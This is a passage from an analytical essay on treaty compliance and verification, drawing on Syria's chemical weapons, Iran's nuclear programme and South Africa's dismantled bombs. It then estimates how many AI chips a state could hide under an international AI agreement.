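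On 9 September the board voted unanimously to end the investigation, and delegates applauded (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past*). AFP's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) notes that North Korea's part is less fully explored and that Grossi had no instructions to pursue it. The uranium metal will stay in Syria under IAEA seals and surveillance. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* objects that Syria has no reactor that could use the uranium or the graphite it also disclosed. Keeping the uranium is at worst hedging, since inspectors know where it is.

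### Joining the chemical treaty under threat

Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, so before then it broke no treaty merely by having chemical weapons. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. President Obama blamed the Syrian government, threatened air strikes and asked Congress to authorise them. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria, its ally, give up the weapons. Syria submitted its accession papers on 14 September, the same day Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate the stock by mid-2014.

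In the payoff model, the threat of attack sharply lowered V′, the value of staying outside the agreement. That made joining attractive to Assad whether or not he meant to comply. The threat did little to raise p, the chance that other members would catch him if he kept something back.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents. French intelligence had publicly estimated the stock at over 1,000 tonnes, so the figure looked credible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, first supervised the destruction of the production equipment. Ships then carried nearly all the chemicals out of the country during the civil war, and the last consignment left in June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed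 most of the rest by January 2016.

### A declaration that kept changing

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check whether the declaration was complete. Over the next ten years Syria amended it about twenty times, adding, among other things, a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. The team raised 26 problems with the declaration and had settled only seven by late 2024. Inspectors also found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients where Syria had declared no such work.

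Many of Syria's corrections to its declaration came only after inspectors had confronted it with evidence, and some of its explanations did not match the samples. Corrections alone would not show bad faith, because honest members also make them, and Syrian officials could say that the war had scattered their records and staff.

In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government and found that the sarin had very likely been made with an ingredient from its original stockpile. This was much stronger evidence than the amendments to Syria's declaration, because Syria had said it had handed over that stockpile. Russia rejected the finding and, that November, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

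A new OPCW team took over assigning blame. It attributed two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack at Ltamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. It later blamed the government for chlorine attacks in 2018 at Saraqib and at Douma, where 43 people died. Syria rejected all of these findings. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so the treaty forbids only its use as a weapon, and a state can own it without declaring it. Destroying Syria's declared stock therefore could not have prevented the chlorine attacks.

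In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had imposed this penalty on any member. The suspension came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah and did Assad very little harm. Individual governments imposed heavier penalties. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017, and joined Britain and France in striking three chemical weapons sites in 2018. No member ever requested a challenge inspection.

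### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

In early 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to chemical weapons, far more than Assad had declared. The new government's representative told the Security Council in June 2026 that the government had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

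The main discovery came in May 2026, when an OPCW team in Syria found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. The OPCW disclosed it in its monthly update of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Britain called the find further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The new government has reasons to discredit Assad, as Yeltsin had to discredit the Soviet regime, but in Syria international inspectors examined the weapons.

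Syria had regained its OPCW vote by July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September it had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Inspectors have not finished their search, and France warned in June that they were only beginning to see how much Assad had hidden.

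### Whether the accession was worth having

Assad almost certainly joined without meaning to comply fully. The hidden munitions, the sarin from the original stock and ten years of evasive answers are hard to explain in any other way. As far as anyone can tell, the deal still eliminated most of his chemical stockpile. If he had kept back a hypothetical 100 tonnes, the deal would have eliminated 93% of the total. He would have had to hide more than 1,300 tonnes for it to have eliminated less than half, and inspectors have reported nothing close to that.

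Assad's later attacks also suggest that he had less sarin. After 2013 his forces mostly used chlorine. They used sarin only occasionally and killed far fewer people with it than at Ghouta. Fear of American strikes is another possible explanation.

Air strikes in 2013 would probably have achieved less. They could have hit only the stores that foreign intelligence knew about, and might have released some of the chemicals. The remaining chemicals would have stayed in a country where Islamic State seized large areas the following year.

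Foreign governments needed Assad's cooperation while the chemicals were being removed, and the threat that had made him join the deal faded. Some officials also overstated what the deal had achieved. In July 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that it had got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out, but inspectors could vouch only for the declared ones. Like Iraq in 1991, Syria gave up roughly what outsiders already knew it had. To get the rest, foreign governments would have had to keep up the pressure after the last declared chemicals were shipped out.

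## Iran: a member whose intentions stayed in dispute

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board closed its Syrian investigation and voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 under a monarchy that fell nine years later. The Islamic Republic that replaced it hid uranium enrichment from inspectors for about 18 years and studied how to build a warhead, but as far as anyone knows it never built one. Governments still disagree about whether it wanted a bomb, the ability to make one quickly, or only nuclear power. Since Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, inspectors have lost track of enough uranium for about ten bombs.

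### One treaty, two governments

The shah's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1968. Iran's safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The shah planned more than twenty power reactors, and German engineers began building two at Bushehr on the Gulf coast. American intelligence analysts judged in 1974 that Iran would want nuclear weapons if other countries had built them by the mid-1980s. They were describing a hedge against other countries' weapons, and nobody has found an Iranian plan from 1970 to break the treaty.

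The revolutionaries of 1979 stopped most of the nuclear work. They revived it in the mid-1980s, during a war in which Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. By Iran's later account, it began work on centrifuges in 1985, and two years later it obtained drawings and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, who also helped North Korea. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China without telling the IAEA.

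"Insincere accession" is therefore the wrong term for Iran. The first known centrifuge work began fifteen years after ratification, and a revolution had replaced the government in between. But the Islamic Republic chose to stay in the treaty, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish a reactor at Bushehr while the secret work continued. A government that inherits a promise and secretly breaks it is as dangerous to the other members as one that signs in bad faith. The Islamic Republic also made new promises in 2003 and 2015, which are a better test of its sincerity than the shah's signature.

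### From Natanz to Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret broke no rule, because Iran then had to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran did commit a violation at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where it had tested centrifuges with some of the undeclared Chinese uranium. It told inspectors that it had developed the centrifuges without nuclear material. It didn't let them take samples at Kalaye until August 2003, after workers had refurbished the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

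The most alarming evidence was that some of those particles were highly enriched, which looked like proof of a bomb programme. The IAEA later concluded that most of the highly enriched particles had probably come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts, as Iran had said. However, Iran had lied about testing centrifuges.

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It applied the protocol from that December until February 2006 but never ratified it. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after the exposure of Natanz, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran resumed enrichment, and the council imposed sanctions.

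In a joint estimate of November 2007, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iran's military had worked on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003 and had then stopped. They had only moderate confidence that the work had not resumed by mid-2007. They defined a weapons programme as warhead design and secret enrichment, so the estimate did not cover the declared plant at Natanz. They also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb. Many people took the estimate to mean that Iran's programme was now peaceful, which went well beyond what the agencies had written.

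In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran had a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had informed the IAEA a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. Iran said it wanted a plant that could survive an air attack, which was believable but did not excuse the secrecy. In 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter reporting rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. In 2007 Iran said it had gone back to the old rule, but the IAEA says a state cannot do that on its own.

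### Warhead research and the 2015 deal

In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence on Iran's weapons research. The agency described a structured programme before the end of 2003 that included work on detonators, tests with high explosives and studies of how to fit a nuclear payload into a missile. Iran called the documents forgeries. In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency confirmed a coordinated effort up to 2003 and some work afterwards. It found no progress beyond feasibility studies and certain technical skills, and no credible sign of weapons work after 2009.

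The board then closed the inquiry so that a new agreement could take effect. Iran's ambassador now cites that closure in his country's defence (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). This defence is weak because the assessment contradicted Iran's claim that it had never done such research.

The agreement Iran had reached with six powers in July 2015 barred it for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67% or keeping more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also let inspectors watch the workshops that made centrifuges. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium (about 90% enriched) for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

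The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Critics objected that the limits would expire and that Iran had never admitted its past research. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse. It contained plans for five warheads and papers from 2003 in which officials discussed continuing some of the research under civilian cover. That May, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed American sanctions. In the payoff model, this removed much of B, the benefit of membership, for a state that was complying.

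Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. That April, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60%.

The stolen archive also helped lead inspectors to old sites that Iran had never declared, where they found traces of uranium. Crisis Group recorded that Iran let them visit two of the sites in 2020, and that in the same period the IAEA could still confirm that no declared material was missing. By September 2024 Iran still had not explained the traces, and it had barred enrichment experts from the inspection team (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over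 undeclared material. The finding concerned old work and Iran's silence about it, and the board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

### A bomb, an option or a power programme

Israel has long maintained that Iran used its membership as cover for a weapons programme. The evidence up to 2003 supports this well, because Iran worked on a warhead design, which has no civilian purpose. Iran also demolished buildings at a suspect site before inspectors could take samples. The evidence from later years fits less well. Iran made its 60% enriched uranium in plants that inspectors visited regularly, and it let them measure the product. A government rushing to build a secret bomb would more likely have used a plant nobody knew about.

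Iranian officials say the programme was always civilian and that foreign pressure forced them to hide parts of it. After the revolution, the German builders abandoned Bushehr, France refused to deliver enriched uranium from a plant that Iran partly owned, and the United States pressed other suppliers to stay away. Later, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, and assassins killed several Iranian scientists. This history could explain secret purchases, a plant under a mountain and a reluctance to let inspectors interview staff, but it cannot explain the warhead studies or the uranium enriched to 60%. Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and Tehran's research reactor uses 20%. Iran is the only member without nuclear weapons of its own to have made and stockpiled uranium at 60%.

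The third possibility is that Iran deliberately stopped short of a weapon. A state that could build a bomb within months partly deters its enemies and has something to trade in negotiations. It can also stay in the treaty and avoid the reaction a nuclear test would bring. Iran's behaviour from 2019 to 2025 looks consistent with this. It raised enrichment after sanctions, sabotage or a killing, and did so openly, which makes sense for a government that wants concessions. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. That June the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* placed Iran "on the threshold of nuclear weapons" and noted that its officials were openly debating the value of a deterrent.

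This strategy depends on rivals believing both that the state could build a bomb and that it has not decided to. The closer the state gets to a bomb, the more it deters rivals, but the less time they would have to react if it decided to build one. A rival that fears missing that decision may attack before it is made, as Israel did in 2025. Complying with a treaty does not protect the state from such an attack, because the rival is responding to what the state could do.

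The best explanation depends on the period. Iran ran a covert weapons programme until 2003, and from then until June 2025 it most likely kept the option of building a bomb without taking it. Sanctions and sabotage made Iran more secretive throughout but were not the original reason for its secrecy. But a weapons programme that was waiting for a good moment would have looked much the same after 2009, and only evidence of new warhead work, or of its absence, could distinguish the two.

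The past may also be a poor guide to what Iran wants now. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. American intelligence believes that the son is far more interested in a bomb than his father was, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). This judgment comes from a government at war with Iran, but the same agencies had concluded that the father opposed a bomb, even though that was inconvenient for Washington. The son also has an obvious motive to want a bomb, because his father died in an air strike. In 2026 Iran threatened to leave the treaty as well, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

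### What the strikes destroyed

Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both governments said they had set the programme back by up to two years. In *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025), Chatham House described that claim as difficult to verify.

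The uranium is harder to destroy than the plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the bombing started, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A hidden plant far smaller than Natanz could finish the enrichment in weeks.

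Supporters of the strikes can reply that they destroyed the machines for making a bomb, while inspectors could only have reported an attempt to build one. This is a serious argument, since Iran had become able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within days. But the strikes also ended the inspections that would have given warning of such an attempt. Grossi withdrew his inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The Iranian government cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had in fact told the board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

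The clearest gap in inspectors' knowledge concerns a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex there, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it held any nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

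In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards new inspections. By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal. The deal's drafters had made sure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this step, and the six old resolutions came back into force on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. The resolutions require Iran to stop all enrichment, but Russia and China say they have no legal force. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November, according to Grossi's statement to the board that month (IAEA (2025)). On 20 November the board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

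American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and the remaining inspections stopped. A memorandum in June was supposed to end the war, and its draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). Within days Iran ruled out inspections of the bombed sites, and American strikes resumed in July. The 60-day period for reaching a nuclear deal ended in August without one.

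In September, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Action by the council is unlikely because Russia and China voted against the report, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran still refuses to send its uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

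### Reading a refusal after an attack

Najafi told the board in September that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran could not be responsible for knowledge lost through a war it did not start. He added that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even one gram. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments replied that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out.

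Najafi is right that the bombing caused the initial loss, and even an honest government might hesitate to show inspectors what had survived while its enemies were threatening to strike again. A refusal is therefore much weaker evidence of cheating now than in May 2025, when it would have been strong evidence. But the strikes don't account for the unexplained uranium traces or the restrictions of 2021, which came before them. A deputy foreign minister said in June that Iran would discuss access only as part of a final agreement that ended all sanctions (Xinhua). If so, Iran is withholding access at least partly to bargain for sanctions relief.

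Nobody outside Iran can be sure where the uranium is. In November 2025 the IAEA still thought it was at its storage sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. In July 2026 Grossi called this only his "general impression". Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the trucks could have been there for repairs or to take the uranium away. A deeper site near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, has halls perhaps 80 to 100 metres underground. Iran has described it as a centrifuge assembly plant, and the IAEA had never inspected it as of the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025).

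Even full access might not settle the matter. After a year-and-a-half gap in monitoring, inspectors would have to measure everything again, some of it under rubble. If they found only 380 of the 441 kilograms of 60% uranium, the missing 61 kilograms would be more than enough for one bomb. Before the strikes, a shortage of that size would have been close to proof of diversion, but now Iran could say that the explosions had scattered the uranium or buried it out of reach.

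## South Africa: a good-faith member with a past to hide

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. It did not admit to the bombs until 24 March 1993. In the twenty months between, it was almost certainly keeping to the treaty, even though it gave inspectors misleading answers about its old weapons sites and its uranium accounts seemed to be missing enough for about two bombs.

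### The order to dismantle

South Africa had refused to sign the treaty in 1968, so it broke no promise by building nuclear weapons. Its government approved a small deterrent in 1974, and a pilot plant near Pretoria produced highly enriched uranium for it from 1978. Each device held about 55 kilograms of the uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Officials say they never meant to use the weapons in battle. If Soviet-backed forces threatened to overwhelm the country, the officials planned to reveal the weapons to Western governments, or test one, to frighten those governments into helping. Many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, did not believe this.

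By late 1989 the plan had lost its purpose. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end apartheid and his country's isolation. On 26 February 1990 he ordered engineers to dismantle the devices and melt down their uranium so that South Africa could join the treaty. Unlike the Soviet leadership, which had expanded its biological programme just before signing, de Klerk ended his nuclear programme more than sixteen months before joining.

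The work ran late, and the last of the uranium left the Circle bomb factory on 6 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa joined and ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect. Workers took out walls and broke up the concrete floor to remove every trace of uranium, so that the government could plausibly deny the programme. Iraq had done much the same at Rashdiya.

South Africa also kept more than it needed to. The fullest technical account of the programme is *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) by Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected it for the IAEA. Kelley says the devices stayed in storage without their uranium until 1993, as a hedge in case the government wanted to restart the programme, though the Institute for Science and International Security dates the destruction of many parts to 1992. The hedge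 was a poor one, because South Africa could not have put the uranium back without inspectors noticing. Still, South Africa secretly owned most of the parts for six bombs while it was a member of the treaty. That keeps it from being a model member, but it still counts as a good-faith one because de Klerk had closed the enrichment plant and given up the uranium.

The treaty did not require new members to confess to past weapons. Waldo Stumpf, the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. He also thought the country's political strife had made an admission difficult.

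### Counting fifteen years of uranium

In October 1991 South Africa sent the IAEA its first declaration, which included several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could weigh and test the listed material, but after Iraq they also wanted to know what South Africa might have left out, so they had to work out how much enriched uranium the pilot plant had ever made.

One method was a uranium balance. An enrichment plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so all of it that goes in must come out in either the enriched product or the depleted waste. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235. The pilot plant's waste averaged about 0.456%, so every tonne of waste implied about 2.6 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) attributed about 295 tonnes of waste to the production of highly enriched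 uranium for weapons, which implies 758 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product.

The plant's records were weakest for its waste. Managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but they had never accurately weighed or tested the depleted uranium, which was worth little. It lay in layers in some 600 cylinders, and its uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. South Africa estimated the standard error of the average content at 0.071 percentage points. Across about 371 tonnes of waste, that comes to 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Doubling that gives a margin of error of 526 kilograms either way at about 95% confidence, enough for about ten bombs.

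| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Production implied by the waste | 758 |
| Margin of error | ± 526 |
| Apparent shortfall | 88 to 105 |
| Stock that South Africa probably declared | 662 ± 49 |

South Africa did not publish the size of its stock, so Cochran inferred the last two figures, partly from Stumpf's remark that the margin of error was more than five times the actual discrepancy. The declared stock would equal about 735 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, enough for twelve bombs, yet South Africa said it had barely enough for six. The likely explanation is that much of the uranium was less enriched than the designers wanted. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) confirms that operating problems left the plant with a considerable amount of uranium enriched to less than 90%.

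The apparent shortfall was very weak evidence of cheating, because it would disappear if the waste averaged 0.48% uranium-235 instead of 0.456%. The balance was equally weak evidence of innocence, since a hidden bomb would have changed it by only about a tenth of the margin of error. Cochran warned that better measurements of the waste could increase the shortfall as easily as eliminate it. An honest member of an AI agreement might have similar trouble accounting for chips that its companies bought years earlier.

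The inspectors therefore also calculated how much the plant could have produced. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep its records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the government at first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. When the inspectors said this was not enough, it added accounts, import data and figures for the plant's electricity use since 1980. The inspectors checked these against one another and looked closely at periods when output had risen or fallen.

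Inspectors interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection by the American national laboratory PNNL, recall reconstructing fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. Forensic experts from several countries dated samples of the records, and their results all matched the dates on the pages. One inspector never doubted the records, because he came to recognise the habits of the operators who filled them in. A forger would have had to imitate those habits while keeping thousands of pages consistent on power use, breakdowns and output.

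In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it noted apparent discrepancies at the pilot plant and at a larger plant that made reactor fuel. Over four more visits, inspectors questioned officials and studied old technical reports, which described chemical losses specific to the plant's process. By September 1993 they had greatly reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the pilot plant's output was consistent with the declared stock. Inspectors had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant, but it mattered less because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

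### What an analyst should have believed in 1992

By late 1992 an outside analyst had good reason to think that South Africa had made nuclear weapons. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States had detected preparations for a nuclear test at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. The press had since reported South Africa's stock of weapon-grade uranium, which was far more than its research reactor needed. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, later said that the IAEA would have had to announce the weapons programme if South Africa had not admitted to it.

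South African officials were still hiding the country's past nuclear weapons programme. When inspectors asked to see Vastrap, they found a metal building and were told that the air force used it as a store and workshop. It was probably the shed that engineers had put up in the 1980s to hide their inspection of a test shaft. The inspectors also visited Building 5000 at the Pelindaba nuclear centre. Officials described it as an abandoned laboratory for reactor experiments, but scientists had used it to test the uranium for their first bomb by briefly starting a chain reaction. South Africa also withheld shipping papers that would have identified its foreign uranium suppliers. The ANC charged that the government might be hiding weapon-grade material.

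Foreign intelligence had directed the inspectors to Building 5000, but it could not settle the question. Declassified files published by the National Security Archive show that American agencies had failed to get past the secrecy around the weapons programme.

The misleading answers were strong evidence of a past programme but weak evidence that any bombs remained, because a government hiding a past programme would have told much the same lies as one hiding existing bombs. Other evidence suggested that South Africa had no secret stock. To hide one, it could legally have destroyed every record more than five years old, and nobody could then have reconstructed the plant's output. It could also have declared much less uranium, since no outsider knew how much it had made. It had dismantled the part of the pilot plant that made highly enriched uranium, and it let inspectors into every place they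 asked to see.

The analyst should have concluded that South Africa had almost certainly built bombs and had probably given them all up. The analyst could reasonably have allowed perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the country had kept enough uranium for a bomb or two. That chance was a good reason to ask for more access, but not to accuse South Africa of breaking the treaty.

The most suspicious step came on 17 March 1993, when de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the bombs. A cheat would have wanted to destroy such papers, but so would a responsible government, because the papers explained how to build a bomb. Inspectors soon recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings. South Africa had also kept the papers that mattered most for verification, including its records of uranium transfers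 and a log book for each completed weapon. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) still concludes from this case that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly.

### Access beyond the legal minimum

After the announcement, South Africa invited the IAEA to visit any site connected with the programme and to ask for access to others case by case. It had no legal duty to offer this. Many of the inspectors had come from Iraq and expected obstruction, but within a day or two they and the South Africans were cooperating.

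The inspectors audited the uranium transfers and found that all the highly enriched uranium sent to the bomb factory had come back. Perricos and a colleague spent about four days in a vault comparing surviving parts with the records of each bomb. Others visited explosives ranges, storage vaults and the old coal mine that had held the first device. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and concrete.

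At a small test bunker near Potchefstroom, inspectors found a metal fragment that unexpectedly carried traces of highly enriched uranium. They questioned the South Africans without revealing the finding. The South Africans said they had machined the metal parts for the test on the same lathes as the uranium for their bombs. This explanation was convincing because they did not know that the inspectors had found the traces.

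De Klerk's motives made the physical evidence easier to believe. He wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and the bombs were an obstacle. Harris, in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, asks whether the government also feared leaving a nuclear arsenal to a democratic, and therefore black, government. That fear would have been a less creditable reason to disarm, but it would have been a reason to dismantle every bomb. It could also have tempted officials to hide some uranium from their successors, so motive alone could not show whether South Africa had hidden anything.

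Later events removed much of the remaining doubt. The ANC came to power in 1994 and would have had good reason to expose a secret stock left by the government it had accused. South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002. Inspectors monitored equipment from the programme until 2004, when they returned to its main sites and found no sign of a revival. Even with a cooperative government, the IAEA took nineteen years to reach its first formal conclusion, in 2010, that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

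### What South Africa left out

South Africa put two subjects off limits. Inspectors could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs, because the answers could have revealed conventional military secrets. They also could not investigate foreign suppliers, who had broken sanctions and might have faced prosecution. Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says they did not prevent the inspectors from reaching a conclusion. But the second restriction may have done harm elsewhere. In 1993 Circle was making magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges, and Kelley thinks this work may have helped A. Q. Khan's network, which supplied Iran and Libya.

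Some of the records were missing or had never existed. Nobody had kept track of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, or documented the dismantling of the first bomb. The government's independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, mainly checked the return of the highly enriched uranium and did not oversee the destruction of other parts. These gaps matter for the history of the programme, but they are weak evidence of a hidden bomb, because a bomb would have needed highly enriched uranium.

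Kelley also disputes South Africa's claim that it built about one device a year in the 1980s. He found that engineers completed most of them in 1988 and 1989, after spending years correcting a serious safety defect. South African History Online notes that some researchers still question whether South Africa fully disclosed its uranium production and foreign help. Their questions have become harder to answer because the IAEA lost most of its detailed files from the 1993 visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year.

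## How large an AI programme a member state could hide

A capable state could probably hide tens of thousands of AI chips from the other members of an agreement, and perhaps several hundred thousand. Within a month, even one thousand chips could exceed the strictest proposed limit on training. It is much less certain that a hidden project could overtake rivals who kept working in the open.

The United States could also cheat, and in one respect more easily than China, although most published estimates treat China as the cheat. Plan A assumes that before a deal the United States would hold about 80% of the world's AI compute and China about 8%, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought. On those figures, the United States would have to divert one in 80 of its chips to hide 1% of the world's total, while China would have to divert one in eight.

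### Chips smuggled into China

The best record of hidden chips comes from smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence for the most powerful AI chips and has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

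This smuggling is evidence that a very large number of chips can cross borders without outsiders being able to count them, since Epoch's highest plausible total is more than five times its lowest. It is not evidence that China would break a promise about AI, because the trade broke American export law rather than a treaty China had joined, and Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips.

Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, made two estimates and combined them. One starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains. These cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in two cases. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips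 in its data centres than it had imported.

Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch discounted them. It then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%, a range influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000.

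The other estimate starts with the market for smuggled chips inside China, where reporters have found dozens of sellers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It repeated this for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was about 700,000 chips.

The two results are fairly close, but the first method depends most on the detection rate, which is not much better than a guess. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar. They add little confidence, because ChinaTalk built on the centre's figure and Epoch took much of its market model from the same source.

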